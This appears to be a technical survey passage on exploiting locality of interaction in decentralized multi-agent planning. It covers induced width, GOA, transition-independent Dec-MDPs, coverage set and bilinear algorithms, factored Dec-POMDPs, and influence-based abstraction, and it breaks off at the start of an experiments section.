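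If an agent has w neighbours left when its turn comes, its table has P^w entries. Filling the table takes P^(w+1) combinations, because the planner must try all P of the agent's own policies for each entry. The work therefore depends mainly on the largest number of neighbours that any agent has left at its turn. This number varies with the order of elimination, and its smallest value over all orders is the induced width of the graph. *Bucket Elimination* (2013) defines the induced width equivalently by going through an ordering of the nodes from last to first and connecting all the earlier neighbours of each node.

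With an order that achieves the induced width w, elimination takes at most about n·P^(w+1) steps. *Cutset Sampling for Bayesian Networks* (2011) gives this bound for networks of random variables. Here, each variable is an agent, and its possible values are the agent's local policies. Some papers include the eliminated agent in the width. For example, *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) equates the induced width with the size of the largest group and writes the exponent as w.

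A tree has induced width 1 because the planner can always eliminate a leaf, which has only one neighbour. This gives the P² in GOA's cost. In a ring, the first agent eliminated has two neighbours, and eliminating it links them, which leaves a smaller ring. The induced width is therefore 2 and the cost is of the order of P³. If every agent is linked to every other, the first one eliminated has n − 1 neighbours, so the planner has to examine all Pⁿ joint policies.

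Elimination can help even in tiny problems. In an example with two-valued variables in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011), enumerating every combination takes 63 arithmetic operations and elimination takes 23. But finding the best elimination order is NP-hard, and for some graphs no order gives a small width. Planners usually rely on a rule of thumb, such as sorting the agents by their number of neighbours, which *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* used in its experiments.

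*Topological Parameters for Time-Space Tradeoff* (Dechter, 2013) compares the time and memory needed by elimination and cutset search. On a ring, the two have the same time bound, because the cutset has one member and the induced width is 2. In general, the induced width is at most one more than the size of the smallest cutset, and it can be far smaller. Elimination is therefore never much slower than cutset search and can be much faster, but its tables may need exponential memory, while cutset search needs only linear memory.

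The difference is large for two parallel rows of ten sensors, where each sensor is linked to those beside it and the one opposite. The smallest cutset has five sensors, one in every second column. Removing them leaves 15 sensors joined in a tree by 14 links, so GOA with a cutset would need 14P⁷ link evaluations, or about 3 × 10²⁴ at T = 3. The induced width is only 2, because a planner can work from one end of the rows to the other. Elimination would therefore examine at most 20P³ combinations, or about 2 × 10¹¹ at T = 3. Its largest tables would have P² entries each, which is 4.8 million at T = 3. At T = 4 they would have 2 × 10¹⁴ entries each, so memory could become the limit before running time does.

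Splitting a policy into smaller decisions does not remove P from any of these counts. *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* (2011) examines this idea in games where each agent acts only once, after receiving a private signal called its type. An agent with |Θ| types and |A| actions has |A|^|Θ| policies, just as a sensor with seven observation histories has 3⁷. The payoff table for a group of k agents has one entry for every combination of their policies, so it has |A|^(|Θ|k) entries, or Pᵏ.

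The proposed alternative gives each type of each agent its own node, so that a node has only |A| possible values. But eliminating a node connects it to every type of the agent's neighbours, so the induced width is at least the number of types, and the amount of computation still grows exponentially with that number. In an example with two types per agent, this graph produces a table with |A|³ entries, while the graph with one node per agent produces one with only |A|².

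### Are binary interactions the right condition?

Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec (2012), in *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search*, say that GOA is likely to outperform general Dec-POMDP solvers when interactions are mainly binary or, more broadly, when each agent's rewards depend on only a few other agents. They see no reason to expect GOA to do better without binary interactions, because all the methods select candidate policies in similar ways.

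The amounts of computation given above let us check this rule by comparing GOA and its natural extensions with brute force. These checks are derivations, not results from the 2012 paper.

If each agent has P possible policies, a reward term that involves k agents has Pᵏ values, one for each combination of their policies. At the extreme, where one term involves all n agents, the planner must examine all Pⁿ joint policies, so the graph saves no work.

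Even one large group can account for nearly all the computation in a network whose interactions are "mainly binary". Suppose almost every reward term involves two sensors but one involves five. At T = 3, a pair requires 4.8 million evaluations, while the group of five requires P⁵, or about 5 × 10¹⁶.

Binary interactions do not guarantee a saving either. With two agents there is only one link, so (n − 1)P² equals Pⁿ and GOA is plain enumeration. With three agents, the work is 2P² for a chain but P³ for a triangle, although both consist entirely of pairs. In a team of ten where every pair shares a reward term, the work is about P¹⁰, the same as for a single group of ten.

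The saving can also be large when agents interact in groups of three. Suppose ten sensors stand in a row and each target needs three adjacent sensors to scan it together, so the groups are {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and so on up to {8, 9, 10}. A planner can eliminate sensor 1 by finding its best reply to each pair of policies for sensors 2 and 3, which takes P³ evaluations. It can then eliminate sensor 2 in the same way and continue along the row. With eight groups, the total is 8P³ evaluations, about the same as for a ring of ten pairs.

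| Reward terms among ten sensors | Largest group | Induced width | Combinations to examine | At T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a chain or a star | 2 | 1 | 9P² | 4.3 × 10⁷ |
| Pairs in a ring | 2 | 2 | about 8P³ | 8.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Overlapping triples in a row | 3 | 2 | about 8P³ | 8.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Every possible pair | 2 | 9 | about P¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10³³ |
| One group of ten | 10 | 9 | P¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10³³ |

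The published GOA could not solve the row of triples, because each agent returns a value for every policy of a single parent, not for every pair of policies. In that narrow sense, Dibangoye and colleagues were right in 2012 that there is no reason to expect it to win. But this is a limit of the published algorithm, not of the problem's structure. Nair and colleagues wrote that GOA requires binary interactions "at present", and Varakantham and colleagues describe their own tree-based algorithms as easy to extend to larger groups.

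The broader version of the rule, which counts how many other agents affect each agent's rewards, comes closer but still measures the wrong thing. In a star, the central agent shares a reward with every other agent, yet the graph is a tree and GOA needs only 9P² evaluations for ten agents. In a square grid of 25 agents, no agent has more than four neighbours, but the induced width is 5. The largest elimination step therefore requires P⁶ evaluations, or about 10²⁰ even when P is 2,187. That is a tiny fraction of P²⁵, but still far too many to compute.

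The saving is large when the team is much larger than w + 1, where w is the induced width. This requires small groups, because a group of k agents makes w at least k − 1, but small groups can still overlap in ways that produce a large width. Pairs are the most favourable case because they are the smallest groups that require coordination, and only pairs can give the minimum of P² for a connected team.

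This rule compares GOA with brute force, while the 2012 prediction compares it with general Dec-POMDP solvers. Those solvers can avoid enumerating every joint policy, some by discarding weak policies early and others by considering fewer histories. GOA as published does neither, so it must examine all P² pairs of policies on each link. On a short chain with a long horizon, a general solver could therefore be faster even though every interaction is binary.

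## A different restriction: transition-independent Dec-MDPs

Locality reduces the number of policy combinations a planner must compare, but not P, the number of policies for each agent. A slightly older model, from *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004), does reduce P. Like the ND-POMDP, it assumes that agents cannot affect one another's states or observations, but it restricts what can be hidden from the team instead of the form of the reward.

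### The model

Their main example is a group of rovers exploring Mars. Each rover has its own area and a limited amount of time, and it does not know in advance how long an experiment will take. The rovers cannot contact each other while they work. Some sites lie on the border between two areas, so two rovers may both visit them. The data the two rovers collect there may be redundant or worth more together, as when two pictures of the same rock allow a 3D model. The value of one rover's work therefore depends on what the other has done, although neither can interfere with the other's work.

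A decentralized Markov decision process (Dec-MDP) is a Dec-POMDP with joint full observability, meaning the agents' combined observations always determine the state. A single agent may still know very little. For example, if two robots on a grid each see only their own cell, their combined observations give the whole state, but neither robot knows where the other is.

When transitions and observations are independent, joint full observability implies that each agent knows its own local state exactly. Goldman and Zilberstein prove this in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011, first published in 2004). The other agents' observations carry no information about that state, so if the pooled observations determine it, the agent's own observations must too. A rover in this model may not know how long its next experiment will take, but it always knows where it is and how much time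 it has left.

| | Transition-independent Dec-MDP | ND-POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | Independent | Independent |
| Observations | Independent | Independent |
| What the pooled observations reveal | The whole state | Possibly only part of the state |
| State that no agent can change | Every agent must observe it | May be hidden |
| Reward | Any function of all the agents' states and actions | A sum of terms over groups of agents |
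| What a policy must remember | The current local state and the time, if any uncontrollable state changes predictably | In general, the whole observation history |
| Complexity | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |

The ND-POMDP is the more general model because a single link may contain every agent. But the Dec-MDP's saving, unlike the ND-POMDP's, does not depend on the links.

### Why the current local state is enough

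Goldman and Zilberstein proved that each agent in a transition-independent Dec-MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on its current local state and the time step. Their proof assumed that the other agents use such policies too. Dibangoye and colleagues removed that assumption in 2012 with a proof that works backwards from the last step.

Take two agents, and let h₁ and h₂ be their histories, which end in the current local states s₁ and s₂. At the last step, agent 1 should choose the action a₁ that maximizes

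Σ P(h₂ | h₁) · R(s₁, s₂, a₁, π₂(h₂)),

where the sum runs over agent 2's possible histories. The key step is that P(h₂ | h₁) = P(h₂), so agent 1's history says nothing about agent 2's. Dibangoye and colleagues omit the details, but they are short. For fixed policies, the probability of a pair of histories is a product of two factors. One contains only agent 1's starting state, moves and actions, and the other contains only agent 2's. The two histories are therefore independent.

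Once P(h₂) replaces P(h₂ | h₁), agent 1's history affects the sum only through s₁, so two histories that end in the same local state have the same best action. The same argument then applies to each earlier step in turn. For example, a robot that slipped twice on the way to a cell should act like one that reached the same cell at the same time without slipping, because its slips are not evidence about the other robot.

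The product requires the agents' starting states to be independent, which a known starting state guarantees. It also fails if the agents observe a shared feature that changes at random. Suppose the weather is sunny or rainy with equal probability at the first step and always cloudy at the second. Agent 2 earns a point for going indoors in rain or outdoors in sun. At the second step, the team earns another point if agent 1, which has no local state, names agent 2's location. The team can earn 2 points if agent 1 remembers the first step's weather, but can average at most 1.5 if agent 1 uses only its current observation. Becker and colleagues mention weather as a possible external feature, but Goldman and Zilberstein's proof covers only features that change predictably, such as time. The rover problems satisfy this condition because time is their only external feature.

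A hidden target breaks the key step in the same way. In the earlier example, two sensors scan a target that is present with probability 1/2. Each reads "present" with probability 0.45, and both do with probability 0.325. If sensor 1 reads "present", the probability that sensor 2 does too rises to 0.325 / 0.45, or about 0.72. If sensor 1 reads "absent", it falls to 0.125 / 0.55, or about 0.23. Sensor 1's history is therefore evidence about sensor 2's history, and so about what sensor 2 will do next. The pooled readings do not determine the state either. Even after two detections, the probability that the target is present is only 0.32 / 0.325, or about 0.985.

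### The effect on the size of a policy

Consider a robot on a 3×3 grid that plans for five steps and observes its starting cell. A policy that uses only the current cell and the time is a table with 9 × 5 = 45 entries. A policy that uses the whole history of cells needs

9 + 9² + 9³ + 9⁴ + 9⁵ = 66,429 entries.

Many of these histories are impossible if the robot moves at most one cell per step. Without them, 2,469 entries remain, and the number still grows exponentially with the horizon.

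With five actions (four directions and staying put), the robot has 5⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10³¹, policies of the smaller kind. The number of history-based policies, which have 66,429 entries each, has 46,432 digits. Each extra step multiplies the smaller number by 5⁹, or about two million, but raises the larger number to roughly its ninth power. The theorem therefore reduces the growth in the number of policies from doubly exponential to exponential in the horizon. A planner still cannot list all the policies, but each one fits in a small table.

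### NP against NEXP

The size of that table explains why the problem is easier. Becker and colleagues, adapting a result by Goldman and Zilberstein, prove that deciding whether a transition-independent Dec-MDP has a joint policy worth at least K is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed joint policy in polynomial time. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, they take a one-step problem studied by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis and represent it as a small Dec-MDP. In the one-step problem, two agents each receive a random number, which becomes a local state in the Dec-MDP, and choose an action. The team's penalty depends on both numbers and both actions. NP is strictly smaller than NEXP, so transition-independent Dec-MDPs are provably easier than general Dec-POMDPs in the worst case.

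Goldman and Zilberstein also identify an even easier class, in which the agents have a single joint goal state and every action costs the same. Each agent can then plan its own quickest route to its part of the goal, which takes polynomial time.

In 2014, Dibangoye and colleagues stated that ND-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, citing the original paper by Nair and colleagues among others, but gave no proof of their own. Goldman and Zilberstein had left open whether problems with independent transitions and observations become easier than NEXP without joint full observability. However, they had excluded states that no agent controls, and the ND-POMDP allows such a state to be hidden. This hidden state makes a direct proof of NEXP-completeness possible, with only a small change to the tiling game of Bernstein and colleagues.

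The unaffectable state generates the game's two grid positions bit by bit. It keeps only a running record of how they compare (whether they are the same or adjacent, for example) and whether either is a square with a prescribed tile, so it needs few states even when the grid is exponentially large. At the last step, a single reward term uses this record to check the two tiles that the agents name. The agents have no local states and neither can affect what the other observes, so the game is an ND-POMDP. Its best joint policy is worth 0 exactly when a valid tiling exists.

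ND-POMDPs are therefore NEXP-hard even with two agents and one binary interaction. They are also in NEXP, under the same limit on the horizon as before, because every ND-POMDP is a Dec-POMDP. The game is not in Becker and colleagues' class because each agent sees a different part of the shared state.

### The coverage set algorithm

Becker and colleagues also gave an optimal algorithm for their model. They write the reward as a local reward for each agent plus a list of joint rewards. Each joint reward cₖ is a bonus or penalty that the team receives if certain events occur for all the agents involved, such as two rovers both collecting data at site k. Because the agents are independent, the value for two agents is

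V₁(π₁) + V₂(π₂) + Σₖ cₖ · pₖ(π₁) · qₖ(π₂),

where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities that agent 1 and agent 2 complete their parts of event k.

Agent 2's policy affects agent 1's best policy only through the numbers qₖ. Once these are fixed, agent 1 can add cₖqₖ to its own reward for event k and solve an ordinary MDP. Very different policies of agent 2 can produce the same numbers, and a single policy of agent 1 is often the best reply to a wide range of values of the qₖ. The coverage set is a set of policies for agent 1 that contains a best reply to every possible combination of the qₖ.

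Suppose each of two rovers has time for only one site. Both can reach a shared site worth 8, and a second visit there adds only half as much, so c = −4. Rover 1 also has a private site worth 6, and rover 2 has one worth 7. If q is the probability that rover 2 visits the shared site, rover 1 earns 8 − 4q by going there and 6 by going to its private site. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It solves rover 1's problem at the extremes. The shared site is best at q = 0, and the private site is best at q = 1.
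2. It finds where the two lines cross, which is at q = 1/2, and solves the problem there. A new policy worth more than 6 would add another line and more crossings to check. Here there is none, so the coverage set has two members.
3. It computes rover 2's best reply to each member. If rover 1 takes the shared site, rover 2 should take its private one, for a total of 15. If rover 1 takes its private site, rover 2 should take the shared one, for a total of 14. The first plan is optimal.

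Each additional joint reward adds a dimension, so the lines become planes and then higher-dimensional surfaces. The number of crossings can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Becker and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 random problems with two rovers and five sites each, and skipped any problem whose coverage set exceeded 600 policies. They solved all the problems with two shared sites, 79 percent of those with three, and 76 percent of those with four. With four shared sites, the shortest run took about 1.5 seconds and the longest about 4 hours.

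The algorithm spent most of that time proving that the coverage set was complete. With four shared sites, it had found an optimal joint policy in 88 percent of the solved problems after 1,000 crossings, while a full run took 18 million crossings on average. But until the run ended, there was no way to tell how good the current policy was.

In larger teams, an agent's search has one dimension for each joint reward that involves it, regardless of how many other joint rewards the team has. Coverage sets are needed only for a group of agents whose removal would leave no links in the graph, such as the middle agent in a chain of three. Choosing a policy from each of these sets is then a DCOP whose variables may have a few hundred values each, instead of one value for every local policy. Sparse interaction therefore helps in this model too, although the theorem about histories does not depend on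 it.

### A bilinear program

Petrik and Zilberstein (2014), in *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning*, a paper that first appeared in 2009, rewrote the two-agent problem in a form that makes sparse joint rewards easier to exploit. Let x hold, for each local state and action of agent 1, the probability that the agent visits that state and takes that action. Let y hold the same probabilities for agent 2. The planner then has to maximize

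r₁ᵀx + xᵀRy + r₂ᵀy,

where r₁ and r₂ are the local rewards and the matrix R contains the joint rewards. The constraints on x and y are separate and linear. They require the probability of entering a state to equal the probability of leaving it. The program is bilinear, meaning that it becomes linear, and easy to solve, when either x or y is fixed.

Improving one agent's policy at a time can get stuck, as on the sensor chain, so Petrik and Zilberstein study how the best total for a given y changes with y. For each fixed x, the total is linear in y. The best total is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. Between any two points on its graph, a convex function never rises above the straight line joining them, so the values at points already tested give an upper bound in the region between them. The policies already found give a lower bound. The algorithm next tests the point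 where the gap between the bounds is widest. It can stop at any time, and the bounds guarantee how far its plan can be from the optimum.

The difficulty depends mainly on how many dimensions of y matter to the joint reward. In the rover tests, with 6 sites, 15 time units and 2 actions, y has 6 × 15 × 2 = 180 entries. But the joint reward depends only on whether agent 2 performs the experiment at each of the five shared sites, not when, so five sums of entries contain all the relevant information. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization, finds such reductions automatically. It can also drop weak interactions, with a bound on the resulting loss.

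Petrik and Zilberstein solved all 200 of their problems with four shared sites, taking less than a second each on average. They describe this as about 10,000 times faster than the coverage set algorithm, but the ratio is rough because it appears to compare their average time with the older algorithm's longest run, on similar but not identical problems and different computers. The commercial solver CPLEX, which did not exploit the limited interaction, solved none of the rover problems within 30 minutes.

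This sparsity differs from the kind GOA uses. GOA has no advantage for a team of two, but the reward on their single link may still depend on only a few events. For more than two agents, the bilinear form requires that each joint reward involve at most two agents and that the graph be bipartite, meaning the agents can be split into two sets with links only between the sets. Bipartite graphs include every tree but not triangles.

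Dibangoye and colleagues note that the bilinear method can still be slow when the agents' rewards often depend on one another, because R is then not sparse. Their Markov policy search, which looks directly for history-free policies, does not need a sparse R.

### Matching the model to the problem

The transition-independent Dec-MDP suits a team of robots that know their own positions and score only when all of them meet in one cell. The reward depends on every robot, so an ND-POMDP would need a single link for the whole team. But each robot can ignore its past, which keeps its policy small.

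The sensor chain suits the ND-POMDP because its targets are hidden and each reward term involves only two sensors. Dibangoye and colleagues list target tracking by sensor networks among the applications of the Dec-MDP. However, their definition builds the state entirely from what the agents observe locally, so it cannot represent a target that the sensors see only through noisy readings.

House Search, an example in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, fits neither model. Two robots move through a house looking for an object, such as a remote control, and receive a penalty for each step until one of them finds it. A Dec-MDP requires the robots' pooled observations to reveal the state, but here they do not, because the object's location is hidden. When either robot detects the object, a "found" flag visible to both switches on. Since either robot can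 change the flag, it cannot be part of the unaffectable state or of one robot's local state, which the other robot must not be able to change.

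## Locality when agents can change one another's situation

In House Search, one robot's actions can change the other's situation, as happens in most teamwork. Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2008) give the example of two robots carrying a chair in *Exploiting Locality of Interaction in Factored Dec-POMDPs*. They show that the value of a joint policy still splits into a sum in such problems, but the groups in the sum grow with the number of steps left to plan.

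### A row of burning houses

The factored Dec-POMDP describes the state by several variables, called factors. For each factor, the model specifies which factors and actions at the previous step affect it. The reward is a sum of local terms, as in an ND-POMDP, but transitions and observations need not be independent.

In their main example, three firefighters work along a row of four houses. At each step, firefighter i goes to house i or house i + 1. Each house has a fire level, with 0 meaning no fire, and the levels change as follows:

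| Firefighters at the house | Change in its fire level |
|---|---|
| None, and the house is burning | Rises by 1 with probability 0.8 if a neighbouring house is burning, or 0.4 if not |
| None, and the house is not burning | Catches fire with probability 0.8 if a neighbouring house is burning |
| One | Falls by 1 with probability 0.6 if a neighbouring house is burning, or 1 if not |
| Two | Falls to 0 |

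A firefighter sees flames at the house it visits with probability 0.2 if the house's fire level is 0, 0.5 if it is 1, and 0.8 if it is higher. After the firefighters act at each step, the team loses points equal to the sum of the four houses' fire levels.

This problem is not an ND-POMDP, because firefighters 1 and 2 can both change the level of house 2, just as both robots can change the "found" flag in House Search. Observations are not independent either, because firefighter 2 is less likely to see flames at house 2 if firefighter 1 puts out the fire there.

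### How the groups grow

At the last step, each local value is the expected reward for one house. The next fire level of house 1 depends on the current levels of houses 1 and 2 and on where firefighter 1 goes, so its term involves only firefighter 1. The term for house 2 involves firefighters 1 and 2 because either can go there.

Oliehoek and colleagues call the factors and agents on which a local value depends its scope. To find the scope one step earlier, they use an operation called the scope backup:

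1. List the factors in the later scope and the next observations of the agents in it. The observations matter because they determine what those agents will do.
2. Find every factor and action at the earlier step that affects anything on this list.
3. Add the scope of the earlier step's own reward term and any agents from the later scope that are still missing.

For house 1, the list contains the levels of houses 1 and 2 and the observation of firefighter 1. The level of house 2 depends on houses 1, 2 and 3 and on firefighters 1 and 2, so firefighter 2 enters the scope. Firefighter 2 can never visit house 1, but it can fight the fire in house 2 and stop it from spreading to house 1.

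For house 2, the list also contains the level of house 3, which firefighter 3 can change. The scope therefore grows to the whole team in a single backup. The other two houses mirror these results:

| Local value | Agents at the last step | Agents one step earlier | Agents two steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| House 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| House 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| House 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
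| House 4 | 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

At the last step, the interaction graph is a chain in which firefighters 1 and 3 share no term. One step earlier, two of the four terms involve all the firefighters, so using the graph no longer reduces the computation. In an ND-POMDP, by contrast, the groups of agents that share a term stay the same size at every step.

An argument like the proof of Proposition 1 shows that the value is a sum at every step. But locality of interaction now holds only within a step, with all earlier and later decisions fixed. Because an agent's neighbourhood changes from step to step, locality no longer applies to the whole policies that GOA compares.

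Locality is lost more gradually in a longer row, where each backup adds at most one firefighter on either side. With ten firefighters, the term for the middle house involves two of them at the last step, four at the step before, and all ten only four steps before the last. A planner could still eliminate agents one at a time if the horizon were very short. For T = 2, each firefighter has 8 policies and each term involves at most four firefighters, giving at most 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations per term. For T = 3, each has 128 policies and the largest terms involve six firefighters, giving 128⁶, or about 4.4 × 10¹², combinations. In an ND-POMDP, a pair of agents with 128 policies each would have 16,384 combinations.

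### Why some of the saving survives

Oliehoek and colleagues therefore plan one step at a time instead of comparing whole policies. A decision rule for a step assigns an action to each observation history that an agent could have by then. With two actions and two observations, the numbers for a horizon of four are:

| Step | Histories of one agent | Decision rules of one agent | Joint decision rules of three agents |
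|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 8 | 256 | 16,777,216 |

The last step has by far the most joint decision rules and the smallest groups. Because its graph is a chain, a planner can find the best joint decision rule by checking about 2 × 256² = 131,072 pairs of individual rules, 128 times fewer than the number of joint rules.

To use this, they treat the last step as a collaborative graphical Bayesian game. Each agent acts once, knowing only its own type, which here is its history. The policy followed so far determines how likely each combination of histories is. The game is collaborative because all agents share one payoff, and graphical because that payoff is a sum of terms that each involve only some of the agents.

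In one such game, the firefighters have just visited houses 1, 2 and 4 and have one action left. Suppose firefighter 1 saw flames at house 1. If it moves to house 2, the expected reward for house 1 falls by 0.85, from −0.25 to −1.10. Depending on what firefighter 2 saw, the expected reward for house 2 rises by 0.50 or 0.55 if firefighter 2 stays there, and by 1.00 or 1.05 if firefighter 2 goes to house 3. Firefighter 1 should therefore stay at house 1 if firefighter 2 always stays at house 2, and move if firefighter 2 always goes to house 3. It can work this out without considering firefighter 3.

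In principle, the planner could use these games at every step. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that solving them in order gives an optimal joint policy if the payoffs include the value of acting optimally afterwards. But finding those payoffs seems to require the optimal policy itself. No rewards follow the last step, so its payoffs are just the immediate rewards, which the planner knows exactly.

Their algorithm, GMAA\*-ELSI (for "exploiting last-stage independence"), therefore changes only the last step of GMAA\*. GMAA\* is a search that extends joint policies one step at a time and uses optimistic estimates to discard unpromising ones. When the search selects a partial policy to complete, GMAA\*-ELSI solves the last-step game by eliminating agents one at a time. The resulting joint policy is still optimal.

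They compared the two versions on the problem with three firefighters and four houses:

| Horizon | Optimal value | GMAA\* | GMAA\*-ELSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5.21 | at most 0.01 s | 0.03 s |
| 3 | −6.65 | 0.15 s | 0.46 s |
| 4 | −7.46 | 4,834.07 s | 12.67 s |

At horizon 4, the new version was about 380 times faster. At horizons 2 and 3 it was slower, because building and solving the graphical games took more time than it saved on such small games. Oliehoek and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and the speedup was measured on one problem at one horizon. However, the comparison isolates the effect of locality well, since both versions search in the same way until the last step.

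Judging by the operation counts, the method would probably not scale to large teams as GOA does. With ten firefighters and a horizon of four, a last-step game would require only about 9 × 256², or 590,000, combinations. But at the step before, the method would have to search 16¹⁰, or about 10¹², joint decision rules, and it has no faster way to do so. *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* extends the graphical games to every step by approximating the payoffs, so the policy is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

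### Summarizing teammates by their influence

An agent often needs to know much less about its teammates than their full policies. *Influence-Based Policy Abstraction for Weakly-Coupled Dec-POMDPs* (Witwicki and Durfee, 2010) describes a satellite that can plan a route for a rover on another planet. The rover needs 6 hours to reach a site without the route, but has a 0.9 probability of getting there in 3 hours with it. The satellite's policy also covers its other tasks, but the rover needs to know only how likely the route is to be ready at each time.

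Witwicki and Durfee call such a summary an influence. It is a probability distribution with enough information about a teammate's policy for an agent to find its own best reply. In the simplest case it is a single number. If a rover can prepare a site only between hours 3 and 4, the next visitor just needs the probability that the site is ready at hour 4. If the rover can prepare it at any time, the influence includes a probability for each hour. If both agents can observe something that affects the work, such as the weather, those probabilities may also depend on its history.

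The coverage set algorithm for transition-independent Dec-MDPs uses the same idea, because agent 2's policy matters to agent 1 only through the probabilities qₖ. Witwicki and Durfee extend the idea to agents that affect one another's transitions. In their model, the transition-decoupled POMDP (TD-POMDP), one agent can set a feature of the state that later affects another agent, but two agents cannot control the same feature. The satellite and rover fit this model, but the firefighters do not, because two of them can change the level of the same house at once.

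When no agent influences itself through a cycle of others, the search for the best joint policy works as follows:

1. The first agent finds every influence that it can exert and, for each one, its own best policy that exerts it.
2. The next agent adds one of these influences to its local model. This turns its problem into an ordinary POMDP, from which it works out its own possible influences in the same way.
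3. The last agent influences no one, so it simply finds its best reply.
4. The agents pass the resulting values back, and each keeps the influence with the highest total.

This resembles GOA, with influences in place of policies. It is exact if each agent's list of influences is complete, and it saves work when many policies have the same influence.

Witwicki and Durfee tested this on random two-agent problems in which one task of a satellite affected one task of a rover. They made the satellite's task easier to summarize by narrowing the time window for it. Their search became much faster as the window shrank, while the running times hardly changed for two optimal planners that search over policies. With wide windows, the advantage was smaller or absent.

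They also solved ten problems with four agents in a chain and a horizon of six, which were too large for the other two planners. The exact search took 3,832 seconds on average, but the times varied widely. An approximate version treats probabilities that lie close together as equal:

| Spacing between probabilities | Value relative to the optimum | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.000 | 3,832 s |
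| 0.01 | 1.000 | 1,985 s |
| 0.05 | 0.991 | 702 s |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 209 s |
| 0.2 | 0.922 | 80 s |

With a spacing of 0.1, the planner was about 18 times faster and lost 1 percent of the value.

*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* extends influences to any factored Dec-POMDP, including problems like House Search. An agent's local model keeps only the factors that matter for its own rewards and observations. An influence gives the probabilities of the outside factors and actions that affect this model, conditional on whatever local history is evidence about them. The paper proves that a best reply in the local model has the same value as a best reply in the full model. This holds for one agent replying to teammates whose policies are fixed, and the paper leaves open how to search over a whole team's influences in the general case.

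The reduction can be very large. Suppose a rover has ten locations, and a satellite has five battery levels, which it observes exactly. After four steps, the rover's full best-reply problem has a million states because it includes every history of the satellite. The local model has 60 states because it tracks only the rover's location and the time, if any, at which the route became available. However, computing the influence still requires tracking 50,000 combinations of battery level and satellite history.

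In House Search, the abstraction can make the problem larger. While the "found" flag is off, a robot's own path and the target's location are evidence about where the other robot has been, so the local model has to store them. With ten rooms, four movement actions and robots that observe their own positions, the full problem after four steps has about 8 × 10¹⁰ states and the local model has about 3 × 10¹¹. If the target stays still and the robots move reliably from known starting points, the full problem has about 3 million states and the local model about 15,000.

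Influences can also provide bounds when exact planning is infeasible. *Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Witwicki, 2015) divides a large team into small subproblems and assumes that the rest of the team influences each one as favourably as possible. The sum of the resulting local values is an upper bound on the value the whole team can achieve. The bound is valid even if every agent eventually affects every other, but the policies the paper compares with it come from approximate planners.

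### Value factorization

Kumar, Zilberstein and Toussaint (2011), in *Scalable Multiagent Planning using Probabilistic Inference*, start from the split in the value instead of the assumptions that produce it. A problem satisfies value factorization if the value of every joint policy π is a sum,

V(π, s) = Σ Vf(πf, sf),

where each value factor f covers some of the agents and some of the state variables. This definition brings several models into one scheme.

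In an ND-POMDP, there is one value factor for each link, as Yeoh, Kumar and Zilberstein, in *Automated Generation of Interaction Graphs for Value-Factored Dec-POMDPs*, set out. In a transition-independent Dec-MDP, the factors likewise follow the terms of the reward. In a TD-POMDP, there is one factor for each agent, and it also contains every agent that influences that agent directly or through others. Kumar, Zilberstein and Toussaint (2015), in *Probabilistic Inference Techniques for Scalable Multiagent Decision Making*, give an example with four agents:

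V(π) = V₁(π₁) + V₂(π₂, π₁) + V₃(π₃, π₁) + V₄(π₄, π₁, π₃).

Agents 2 and 4 share no factor here. But if each agent in a chain influences the next, the last agent's factor includes every agent on the team.

These decompositions are exact, but they do not by themselves make optimal planning easier. Any Dec-POMDP satisfies the definition with a single factor that contains everything, so finding an optimal policy remains NEXP-hard. The firefighting problem also satisfies it in this way, so when Oliehoek, Spaan and Witwicki say that a larger version of that problem has no value factorization, they mean that it cannot be split into small factors.

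Kumar and colleagues build an approximate planning algorithm on this property. It gives each agent a controller with a few memory states instead of a full observation history. In each round, the algorithm calculates separately for every value factor how much each action in each memory state contributes to the expected reward. Each agent then adds up the contributions from all its factors and makes the more valuable actions more likely.

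The calculations within a round are exact, and the value of the joint policy never falls from one round to the next. But a small controller may be unable to represent the best policy, and the algorithm may reach only a locally optimal one. The planner avoids listing each agent's policies, whose number P dominates GOA's computation. Kumar and colleagues show that the computation in each round grows linearly with the number of connections between agents and factors, and exponentially only with the number of agents in the largest factor.

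## Timed tests of optimal planners on sensor networks

Based on operation counts, an optimal planner should gain a great deal from a sparse graph, but the counts don't show how long each operation takes or how many operations a better search could skip. Nair and colleagues timed GOA and several local searches in 2005, and Varakantham and colleagues timed GOA against a newer optimal planner, SPIDER, in 2007.

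### The 2005 experiment

The 2005 tests used three versions of the sensor problem. The first is the chain of three sensors from the earlier examples. The second is a chain of four, which adds a second possible location for target 2, between sensors 3 and 4. The third has five sensors arranged in a P, with four in a ring and the fifth attached to one of them. In this network, target 1 has three possible locations, target 2 has two, and every sensor has a fourth action that scans north and south.

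| Network | Unaffectable states | Actions per sensor | Local policies per sensor at T = 3 | GOA timed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three | 4 | 3 | 2,187 | Yes |
| Chain of four | 6 | 3 | 2,187 | Yes |
| P of five | 12 | 4 | 16,384 | No |

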